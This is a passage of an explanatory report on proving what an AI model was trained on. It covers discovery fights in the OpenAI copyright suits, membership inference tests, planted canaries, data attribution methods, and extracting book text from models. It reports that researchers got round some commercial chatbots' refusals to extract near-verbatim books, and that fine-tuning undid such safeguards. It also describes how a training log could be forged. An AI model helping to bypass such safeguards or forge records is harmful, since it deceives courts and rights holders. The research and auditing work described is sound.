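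OpenAI's earlier letters and court statements, which the publishers quote to attack them, give a fuller idea of its defence. In February 2025 it told the court that the Giraffe tool the plaintiffs had identified did not work in a way that matched their request. A year later its lawyer argued that the project's tests addressed a different question from the plaintiffs', while acknowledging that the two were "closely related". When the publishers pursued a dataset of 78 million conversations in 2026, OpenAI replied that it had been available on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers say it was so well hidden there that OpenAI itself may not have known it was there, and both accounts could be true.

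Some rulings have favoured OpenAI. Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al* records that in January 2026 the magistrate judge largely rejected requests by authors and publishers to expand discovery. She also declined, for the time being, to make OpenAI produce or list tests from Project Giraffe that it had run since the litigation began. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 the court granted its motion concerning a key study that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded without saying so, and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study. It also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models.

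The court does not appear to have decided the sanctions motion by late November 2026. OpenAI's page about the case listed no ruling on the motion at that point, and news coverage since September had reported none. OpenAI's page is not a neutral record of the case, but the press would almost certainly have reported a decision on a motion this serious.

### Conversation logs and the duty to keep them

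Some of the hardest fighting has been over records of what users asked ChatGPT and what it answered. The plaintiffs sought a sample of 120 million conversations in July 2025, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI then resisted handing over all 20 million, citing its users' privacy, but Wang ordered it to, and Stein upheld her order in January 2026. The first version OpenAI produced had 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable". In March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced its filter against regurgitation. In its September 2026 brief, OpenAI reported that its expert had found only 24 verbatim copies of the plaintiffs' works in the 20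 million conversations. The publishers call that sample skewed. Whichever side is right, logs of a model's answers are poor evidence of what shaped it, because a model can train on an article and never repeat it.

The preservation dispute is more relevant to training records, because it shows how a preservation duty applies to a system that deletes data by default. The Times reminded OpenAI in January 2024 to keep the models' output. A year later the publishers asked for an order, and OpenAI answered that it could not keep only the conversations that referred to their content. On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...". The order covered even chats that users had chosen to delete, and OpenAI publicly objected on the users' behalf. The parties agreed to end the continuing duty that October, in the US District Court for the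 Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI never properly complied. They claim that it deleted billions of conversations after the first lawsuit, and that deletions while the order was in force removed about 5% of the agreed sample of 20 million before OpenAI produced it. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang remarked, but did not formally find, that there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether" the company had complied.

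If the allegation is right, a direct court order did not stop an automated deletion process at a company with ample resources. If OpenAI is right that it couldn't separate the relevant conversations from the rest, the order left it to either keep everything or lose evidence. To avoid this choice for its training records, a developer would have to decide what to keep before anyone sues.

### What became of the original question

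More than two and a half years after the first requests, OpenAI still refers to its "alleged use" of the plaintiffs' articles. In its September 2026 brief, OpenAI acknowledges that it trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl and on other web datasets, and that some of the pages contained news articles. It doesn't concede in the brief that it trained on any particular article in the lawsuit. Its defence doesn't require that concession, because it argues that any such training would be fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

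PPC Land reports that the plaintiffs are suing over more than 10.8 million works, about 6 million of them from the Times. It also reports that, according to OpenAI, the plaintiffs' own experts contend that only 6.3 million were used in training. OpenAI argues that there is no evidence of copying for the remaining 4.5 million. So the plaintiffs' experts, not OpenAI, had to answer whether the works were in the training data, and they did so for about 58% of them.

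For the other 42%, a search that found nothing leaves some doubt. In a copyright case, this uncertainty hurts the claimant, who has to prove copying. A safety investigator would worry about it too, because a missing document could be the one that mattered.

Even when a developer is confirmed to have a copy of a work, the parties may still dispute whether it trained on that copy. Copyright claimants have fought Google over confirming that it used the datasets it had acquired, and Meta over whether its fine-tuning data, a form of post-training data, contained their books.

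The OpenAI litigation may not settle the matter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, noted in early November that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which would decide issues without a trial. If Judge Stein accepts the fair use defence, exactly which articles OpenAI trained on may never matter legally.

### Books1 and Books2

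The basic facts about OpenAI's use of the authors' books are much clearer, and the dispute is about its decision to delete the datasets made from them. According to *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books in 2018 from Library Genesis, a website the authors call a notorious "shadow library". OpenAI made two datasets from these books, Books1 and Books2, and used both to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted the datasets in mid-2022.

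The authors wanted to know why. If OpenAI deleted the books because it knew it had no right to them, that could help to show wilful infringement, for which a court can award up to $150,000 per work. OpenAI's position on the reason changed several times, at least in its wording:

| Date | What OpenAI told the authors or the court |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | It had stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and deleted them "due to their non-use" |
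| April 2024 | The same, adding that no one had yet sued when it deleted them |
| January 2025 | Its corporate witness testified that lawyers were involved in the decision; counsel then blocked further questions |
| May 2025 | The reasons were privileged, but it would not stop the authors from exploring non-use |
| June 2025 | It withdrew both 2024 documents and replaced them with versions that left out non-use as a reason |
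| July 2025 | It did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons |

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. A client can waive (lose) this privilege, for instance by revealing part of the advice and withholding the rest. On 24 November 2025, Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived the privilege for its 2022 communications about the deletion and about Library Genesis. She had read a sample of them privately. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that she thought them "likely probative of willfulness".

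She gave three reasons. First, if all of OpenAI's reasons for the deletion were privileged, it had disclosed a privileged one when it gave non-use as a reason. Second, it had made its claims of privilege a "moving target". Third, by denying that it had infringed wilfully, it had in effect claimed good faith, which made its lawyers' advice relevant.

Stein rejected all three on 6 February 2026 and set the order aside. He reasoned that the words "due to non-use" reveal no legal advice, so OpenAI had disclosed no privileged communication. He also found that OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege over its exchanges with lawyers, even if it later worded the claim in an "inartful" way. The good-faith argument failed because the authors have to prove wilfulness, and a defendant can deny it without making a claim about its own beliefs.

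To keep the messages private, OpenAI has promised not to defend itself by offering evidence that it believed its conduct was lawful. This is a real concession, because a successful good-faith defence can reduce damages to $200 per infringement.

Stein also agreed with Wang in rejecting the authors' argument that the messages lost their protection because they furthered a crime or fraud. The authors planned a separate motion over the destruction of the books data itself, according to the publishers' July filing.

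The deletion was not complete, and OpenAI later recovered versions of both datasets. It gave them to the authors, who contend that the recovered versions have gaps. A company that says it deleted a dataset is making a claim about every copy in every backup, which is as hard to support as a claim that it never had the data. The recovered files can prove that a book was in the data but, if the authors are right about the gaps, not that a book was absent.

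### How far decision questions can reach

After two years of litigation over OpenAI's deletion of the books, the authors had learned when the company made the decision, who was involved, and that lawyers took part, but not why it deleted them. OpenAI had first offered a reason and then declined to stand by it.

Opponents can still ask about a deletion after Stein's ruling, because privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. Stein said OpenAI had improperly instructed its witness not to answer a question about non-privileged facts. Opponents can ask when a dataset was last used, who had access to it, who approved its removal and what else the company deleted that month. If the deletion followed a routine storage review, there should be an ordinary record of the review.

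The same distinction would apply in the warfarin case. Suppose that, before launch, a safety team found that the chatbot gave reassuring answers about dangerous drug combinations, then asked the company's lawyers whether it could release the model anyway. The request and the lawyers' reply would be privileged, but the test results would not become privileged just because someone attached them to the request. The injured man could probably establish what the company knew, but he might never see the discussion in which it decided to go ahead.

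Records that people make without a lawyer are more exposed to disclosure. Bloomberg Law reported that Wang's March 2026 order about the 88 million logs also required OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal. A journal may be more informative about a company's training data decisions than the minutes of a meeting that lawyers attended.

This gives companies a reason to involve lawyers early and write little down. That is an ordinary frustration for a copyright claimant, but it is a more serious problem for anyone trying to learn why a model went wrong, because the reasons behind a decision can be what the next developer most needs to know. It would be much harder to claim privilege over a log that engineers keep in the normal course of work, recording who approved each change and the business or technical reason for it.

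### Telling the failures apart

A company that answers "we don't know" may have no way to find out, may have kept no record, may have sent a witness who hadn't looked, or may know and prefer not to say. Outsiders can't always tell which of these is true. After reviewing the video of Monaco's testimony, Wang still could not tell whether he had prepared too little, prepared in the wrong way or misunderstood what the rule required.

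Technical obstacles explain less of the difficulty than OpenAI's first answer implied. Experts could search the company's training data, and they eventually identified millions of articles in it. OpenAI had a stronger technical objection to sharing its conversation logs, which it had compressed for long-term storage. An engineer would have had to retrieve and unpack them, then remove personal details, before anyone outside the company could see them. But the publishers allege that OpenAI had already prepared tens of millions of conversations for its own tests.

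The problems with the records were more lasting. Nobody can restore a deleted dataset with certainty, or count test runs that no one logged. OpenAI also told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. These problems can arise without bad faith, since engineers routinely discard data they no longer use and leave files unexplained because their colleagues know what they mean.

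Poor preparation is the best-established failure, because a court found it, and also the easiest to fix. Monaco could have called the three colleagues he named. But the immediate penalty was only a warning and half a day of further testimony, which OpenAI had already agreed to give. That gives a company in litigation worth billions little incentive to spend weeks interviewing engineers.

The most serious charge is lack of candour, which remains unproved. To test it, someone has to compare what the company told the court on a given date with what its engineers had done by then. That requires dated code, logs of past searches and a witness who can explain them. The publishers made progress partly through luck, because the name of an internal project appeared in a list of search terms, and a later investigator may not find a similar clue.

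## Can an outsider check the answer by testing the finished model?

A claimant who doubts a company's account of its training data may prefer to test the model itself. The method, called membership inference, comes from privacy research. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tested it on much simpler systems than chatbots in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, so learning that someone was in the data would reveal that they had been in hospital.

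### Scoring a text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and training on a text makes that text's tokens a little more probable. The simplest test averages the logarithms of the probabilities of all the tokens in the text. Suppose a model gives three tokens of the warfarin thread probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, and the average is −1.54.

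That number says little by itself, because a cliché scores well on any model. A better test subtracts the score from a reference model, ideally one that is nearly identical but never saw the text. If the reference gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, its average is −1.77 and the difference is 0.23. In symbols, for a text *x*, a target model *f* and a reference model *r*,

*s*(*x*) = *L*<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*) − *L*<sub>*r*</sub>(*x*),

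where *L* is the average log-probability. The tester then picks a threshold, for instance one that only 1% of texts known to be outside the training data exceed, and flags any text that scores above it.

Anyone can compute this for an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. Commercial chatbots often return only text, so a claimant would probably need a court to order access to the probabilities.

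### What the error rates mean for 1,000 works

Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 works, and the developer trained on 100 of them. The test detects 20% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Not in the training data | 9 | 891 | 900 |

Of the 29 works the test flagged, 20 were in training, so about 69% of the accusations are right. The test misses another 80 works that were in training. These make up 8% of the 971 works it did not flag, compared with 10% of all 1,000 works, so a negative result gives the publisher almost no information.

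The 69% also depends on how many of the works the developer used. If the developer had trained on only 10 of the 1,000, the same test would produce two correct hits and about ten false ones. A claimant usually doesn't know how many were used, since that is what the lawsuit is about.

### How good the best tests are

A detection rate of 20% at a 1% false alarm rate is generous for long texts that the model saw once. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually well-controlled test on OLMo 2 1B, one of Ai2's open models. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to train on. They then repeated a 50-billion-token late stage of Ai2's training with the same data in the same order, except that the chosen documents replaced about 0.2% of it. This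 made Ai2's original model a nearly perfect reference.

Training on a document once made its tokens about 2% more probable on average, relative to its partner's. The document used in training gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so training clearly left a trace. But documents varied so much that a single threshold with a 1% false alarm rate caught only 3.8% of the documents used in training. In the publisher's example, that would mean about four correct matches and nine false ones. A refined score raised the detection rate to 8.8%.

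Forum posts were much easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the basic test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. To match that result, the expert for the man who took warfarin would need a near-perfect reference and comparable posts known to be outside the training data. The expert would also be testing a finished chatbot, and post-training made detection less accurate. A common measure of these tests is the AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Post-training lowered the AUC for the StackExchange posts from 0.962 to 0.745.

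Detection improves with repeated exposure. For scientific papers, Banaei and colleagues detected 6% after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The later figures are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs.

The evidence so far is discouraging, although better tests or larger models might give better results. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to run one of the most powerful known tests. On models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest, with about a billion weights, it was 0.553. Of the 1,000 texts that the test flagged most confidently for one model, 713 had been in its training data. Picking texts at random would have found about 500, because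 half of all the candidates had been in the training data.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on models with up to 32 billion weights. Two methods tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them is among the simplest, and adjusts the model's score for how far ordinary compression software can shrink the text. Average performance improved with model size up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off. But on school mathematics problems from curated datasets, AUCs were close to 1 for the largest models, so the tests can work well on some kinds of data.

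### The missing comparison model

An outsider faces a more basic difficulty with a closed model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can measure the false alarm rate. The rate that matters for an accusation is the probability that the test would flag this text if the developer had trained the same model without it:

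FPR = Pr[ *s*(*x*) exceeds the threshold | *f* trained without *x* ].

Estimating the effect of *x* requires models trained without it. An outsider can't make them, because the training data and procedure are secret and the cost would be enormous.

Researchers usually test *other* texts on the *same* model instead, which can give the wrong answer even in principle. Suppose half of all models trained without the warfarin thread would happen to predict it unusually well, but none would predict the comparison threads unusually well. The measured false alarm rate would be zero, but the true rate for the warfarin thread would be 50%.

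Suitable comparison texts are also hard to find. A newspaper could use articles published after the model's training ended, but those mention new events, and the model may predict them less well for that reason alone. Shi and colleagues changed some methods' AUCs by as much as 0.42, in either direction, by using less well-matched texts. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff date are more alike, but the developer may have last crawled the newspaper a year earlier and so missed both sets.

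Zhang and colleagues argue that unpublished drafts, which the developer cannot have trained on, are a flawed comparison for published text because publication changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about the character.

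Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect. Training a model on scientific papers also raised the probability it assigned to similar papers that they had not added to the training data. This increase was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper. When they compared 13 papers that were not in the training data with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly flagged the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Rezaei and Liu had warned in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) that a developer could discredit an auditor in front of a judge or jury by pointing to false alarms on data that closely resembles the training data.

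Zhang and colleagues' argument seems right for an outsider testing one ordinary text on a closed model. An expert with access to the training data could build a good reference model. One that Ai2 had trained on the same data in a different order preserved 92% of the ideal reference's AUC advantage over guessing. But anyone with that data could search it for the text with far less effort.

### Marker texts planted in advance

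A publisher can avoid the problem by adding a random code, often called a canary, to each page before the developer collects the data, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Suppose a news site draws a nine-digit code at random and hides it in a page. Later, someone computes the model's score for the real code and for the other codes the site could have drawn, and ranks them. If the model never trained on the code, and nothing else in its training data depended on it, the real code is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. With *N* possible codes, the chance that it ranks among the top *k* is at most *k*/*N*. A test that flags the model only when the real code ranks in the top 1% therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 1%, and it doesn't require training another model.

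The publisher must be able to prove that it drew the code at random before publication. The code should also mean nothing to readers, so that they don't copy it or write about it. A low ranking doesn't show that the page was absent, since the developer's software may have removed hidden text, or one exposure may have left too faint a trace. Repeating a code across many pages would strengthen the trace, but developers' deduplication software is designed to find such repetition.

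Watermarking spreads the marker through the prose. Software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then nudges the text towards green ones. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference. Zhang and colleagues report that testers can detect it when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. Hardly any publisher supplies that much of a pretraining corpus, so watermarking seems more practical for smaller datasets. Neither method can help with text that nobody marked, such as an old forum thread.

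### Testing a whole collection

In the example of 1,000 works, the publisher could not be sure about any one of the 29 hits. But if the developer had used none of the works, a 1% false alarm rate would have produced only about ten hits. The excess is good evidence that the developer used some of the works, provided the 1% rate is accurate.

*Dataset inference* develops this idea by combining weak evidence from many texts. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes it as a much easier statistical problem than identifying one text. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the average difference within a pair was 0.71 times its standard deviation. Averaging *n* pairs shrinks the noise by a factor of √*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about

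*n* = ((1.64 + 0.84) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.2,

or 13 pairs in practice. With a weaker reference, a published checkpoint from before the final training stage, they needed 87.

A newspaper with a large archive can easily supply 87 articles, but finding 87 comparable articles that the developer certainly did not use is much harder. If the comparison articles differ systematically from the newspaper's, a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Dataset inference is promising for a publisher that kept suitable comparison texts, but of little use to someone asking about one thread.

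### Getting the text back out

If a model reproduces several hundred words of an unusual text from a short prompt, coincidence is not a serious explanation. Zhang and colleagues give a rough bound on the probability of such a coincidence. If someone tries |*P*| prompts and there are |*U*| equally plausible continuations, a model that never trained on the text has at most about a |*P*|/|*U*| chance of producing it. For a long passage of original prose, |*U*| is extremely large.

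A claimant should choose a passage that is hard to predict, though. In Liu and colleagues' retraining experiment, models completed passages that had been deleted from their data, including a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that the texts OLMo 2 1B could complete word for word included many software licences.

Books are well suited to this kind of test. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and reproduced nearly all of that book when given its first few words.

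Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, but they can still release long passages. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the opening of a book and asked for the next words. If the reply was close enough, the researchers kept asking the chatbot to continue. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while the researchers first had to get round the safeguards of the other two. These were the results for the same *Harry Potter* book:

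| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. Most of the books they chose were ones Llama was known to have memorised, yet most runs recovered no more than 10% of a book. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and extraction failed at the first step, as expected.

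These results are strong evidence that the recovered passages were in the training data. They don't show where the developer got the passages, which could have come from a licensed edition, a pirated library or long quotations on websites. They also don't show that the developer trained on the whole book, unless the model reproduces nearly all of it.

A failed extraction is much weaker evidence, partly because safeguards can hide what the model has memorised. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text when they restarted from the opening of each chapter and retried after refusals. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) further trained three commercial models to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the additional training data. After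 training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, they reproduced passages from books by more than 30 other authors, so they had apparently memorised those books earlier.

A model can also train on a text without memorising it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their test had correctly identified as training data. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A forum thread that appeared once in the training data would probably be just as hard to recover, though it could still have influenced the chatbot's advice.

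### Answering a positive test with a forged record

A developer might respond to a positive test by producing a training log that doesn't include the disputed text. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how someone could forge such a log. A detailed log lists the batch of examples used at each step and the resulting weights. A checker reruns each step and confirms that it produces the recorded weights, within a small tolerance. To remove an example from the log, the forger takes each batch that contained it and searches for a substitute that would have changed the weights in almost the same way.

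The researchers produced valid logs for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method failed for unusual examples, presumably because no other images would have changed the weights in the same way. These were small image models, and forging a log for a large language model would take far more computing power.

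Used honestly, such a log would prove only that the developer *could* have obtained nearly the same model without the text. That possibility may not help the developer much in a civil case, where the claimant needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Presenting the log as the true history would be fraud, but a checker who only reran the steps would not catch it. This is a reason to lock the record before a dispute begins.

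### Asking the model

The easiest test is to ask the chatbot whether it was trained on the thread, but its answer is weak evidence either way. Training adjusts the model's weights without attaching a source to what it learns, and the developer doesn't normally give the finished model a list of its training documents. The model produces a plausible reply, as it does to any other question.

The model's answer may have nothing to do with the thread. A "yes" may follow the wording of the question or repeat news stories about what the company trained on. A "no" may be a stock answer that the developer taught the model in post-training or wrote into the system prompt.

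A model's knowledge of what a text says is not much better evidence that it was trained on that text. Zhang and colleagues note that authors suing OpenAI relied on ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books, and that a model could have learned enough to do this from the books' Wikipedia pages. More careful prompting has not solved the problem either. Two of the methods that Shi and colleagues tested give the model specially designed prompts instead of reading its probabilities, and both had an average AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing.

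An expert who still wanted to use the chatbot's answers could ask the same question about 100 invented threads. If it answered "yes" for 40 of them, its "yes" about the real one would be very weak evidence. A long and accurate quotation from the thread would be far more useful, because the expert could compare it with the original without relying on what the chatbot said about itself.

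## Can data attribution show which training data caused a behaviour?

Even if the injured man proves that the developer trained on the warfarin thread, he still has to show that the thread led to the advice he received. Data attribution methods address this causal question by scoring how much each training example contributed to a given output.

### The effect of taking one example away

Researchers usually define an example's contribution by imagining its absence. A developer trains the model on all the data, trains it again without example *z*, and compares how well the two versions predict an answer *q*:

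*τ*(*z*, *q*) = *L*(*q*; *θ*<sub>−*z*</sub>) − *L*(*q*; *θ*).

Here *θ* stands for the original model's weights and *θ*<sub>−*z*</sub> for the retrained model's. *L* is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the answer. Suppose the original model gives "a short course is fine" a probability of 0.6, and the model retrained without the thread gives it 0.3. The loss rises from 0.51 to 1.20, so the thread's contribution is 0.69. A negative contribution would mean the thread made the answer less likely.

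This definition resembles the legal "but for" test for causation, under which a court considers whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. But no developer can retrain a model once for each of several billion documents, so attribution methods use the existing model to estimate the result of retraining.

### The influence function

The best-known estimate, the influence function, comes from a branch of statistics that studies how much a result depends on individual data points. In place of deleting an example, it calculates what would happen if the example counted very slightly less in training, then extends that trend in a straight line until the example counts for nothing. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out the derivation. For a training set of *n* examples, it gives

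*τ*(*z*, *q*) ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*q*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*).

The last term, ∇*L*(*z*), is the training gradient. It lists, for every weight in the model, how quickly the loss on the thread would change if that weight increased. Training on the thread moves the weights in the opposite direction to lower the loss. The first gradient, ∇*L*(*q*), is the same kind of list for the disputed answer. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training that made the thread more probable also made the answer more probable.

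The matrix *H* between them, called the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average loss over all the training data as the weights change. In directions where the loss rises steeply, many other examples constrain the weights, so deleting one document hardly moves them. In flatter directions, the same deletion moves them further. Multiplying by the inverse of *H* accounts for this difference.

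The formula is easy to check on a model with a single weight, *θ*, that learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Let the loss on a number *x* be ½(*x* − *θ*)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, *θ* = 4. The gradient for 10 is then 4 − 10 = −6, and *H* is 1. The query gradient is also 1, because the quantity of interest is *θ* itself. The formula predicts that removing 10 will change the mean by (1/4) × (−6) = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2.

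The estimate is too small because the mean falls faster as the 10 counts for less and the other three numbers count for more. For a mean of *n* numbers, the formula gives a fraction (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true shift, which is three quarters here and almost all of it for a million numbers. The error returns if someone removes a large group at once. If they deleted 250,000 of the million numbers together, the formula would again give only three quarters of the shift.

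### Where language models depart from the theory

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Large networks have many settings of the weights that work about equally well, and developers normally stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that *H* may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions, so the formula no longer describes a return to a minimum. Researchers usually replace *H* with a better-behaved matrix and add a small constant to its diagonal, a step called damping. These changes make the calculation possible, but the result may no longer estimate the effect of deleting the example and retraining.

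The size of the matrix is another obstacle. For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* has 49 quintillion entries. At four bytes each, they would fill nearly 200 million terabytes.

Gradient similarity measures only how closely the two gradients point in the same direction, so it doesn't need the matrix. It takes little compute, but it ignores how strongly the rest of the data constrains each weight.

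*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method designed at Google DeepMind to search an entire pretraining corpus using a rough version of the curvature. TrackStar compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 by random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. It then gives less weight to directions that are common to many examples, and scales every gradient to the same length so that long or unusual documents don't dominate. The developer can compute the compressed gradients once and reuse them for every later question.

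K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer separately by combining two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full block of the Hessian would have 281 trillion entries, while the two K-FAC matrices have about 34 million in total. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects some of the error but requires another pass through the data.

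### Following the training run

All of these methods work from the finished model. Unrolling methods instead follow the training run step by step and calculate how a small change in the weight given to one example would have affected the final model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that this can account for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and for when the example appeared in training. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that the 2024 paper's method, SOURCE, reduces computation by dividing the run into segments and treating the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each.

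The most accurate results so far come from a method that calculates the exact derivative through the whole training run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) tested it by deleting a random 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing the actual change in loss with the predicted change. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they trained further on sample instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the earlier methods.

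Those figures are impressive, but they depend on the developer holding the starting weights and data order fixed and using a "smooth" training procedure, meaning one in which a small change in the data weights changes the gradients only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard procedures are not smooth, although developers can often design a similar one that is. But an expert investigating an existing chatbot can't change how it was trained. The tests also involved predicting the effect of removing random groups of examples, which is easier than predicting the effect of removing one forum thread.

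According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one calculation scores every training example for a single answer and takes about as much compute as the training run itself. This is prohibitive for researchers who want to study thousands of answers. But a court case might depend on only one, and the compute required could be reasonable for a small model or a short post-training stage.

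### When the same data gives a different model

Training twice on identical data normally produces two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A difference between the model trained with the thread and the one trained without it may therefore be due to this randomness rather than the thread.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small image classifiers repeatedly with and without a given image. Random variation between runs was often larger than the effect of the image. Few pairs of training and test images showed a consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution scores only in those cases. Their training sets held at most 500 images, so the effect of one document among billions would presumably be even harder to separate from random variation,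 unless that document was the only source of some fact.

Averaging over many runs can miss an example's effect on how much models vary between runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) compare the range of models that training could produce with and without an example. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. They found images of handwritten digits with a similar effect and confirmed it by retraining. A safety investigator would want to know if a document had likewise made an occasional dangerous version of a chatbot more likely, which could happen without any change in the chatbot's average behaviour.

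They also prove that, under certain conditions, the influence function approximates the result of unrolling a sufficiently long training run, even if the loss has more than one minimum. This gives the influence function firmer support than its original derivation did.

In a lawsuit, this random variation makes it unclear which alternative model to compare with the man's chatbot. Suppose that 60% of models trained with the warfarin thread would give the bad advice, compared with 40% of models trained without it, and that the thread never prevents the advice in a run that would otherwise have produced it. Then, of every 60 models that gave the advice after training on the thread, 40 would have given it anyway. The chance that the thread made the difference for the man's chatbot is therefore 20 in 60, or one third. If the thread never prevents the advice, it would have to more than double the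 share of models that give it before it was more likely than not to have made the difference.

Ilyas and Engstrom prefer to ask about the specific model, with the starting weights and data order fixed. This question has a definite answer and is closer to the legal one, since only one chatbot advised the man. But the answer may depend heavily on chance. It would be odd to blame the thread just because deleting it would have changed the advice, if deleting an unrelated recipe would have changed it too.

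### A test with a known source

To test whether attribution methods identify the right data, researchers need a behaviour whose source they already know. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) created such cases by training pairs of models. They trained one model on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus minus every example they could find of a particular property. If only the first model learned the behaviour, the removed examples must have been the source, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

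The models were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and used the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The properties tested were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts, such as which city is a country's capital. The grammar test compared a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Removing the relevant data usually lowered accuracy. For example, on words like "anymore", which normally need a negative, the largest model's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

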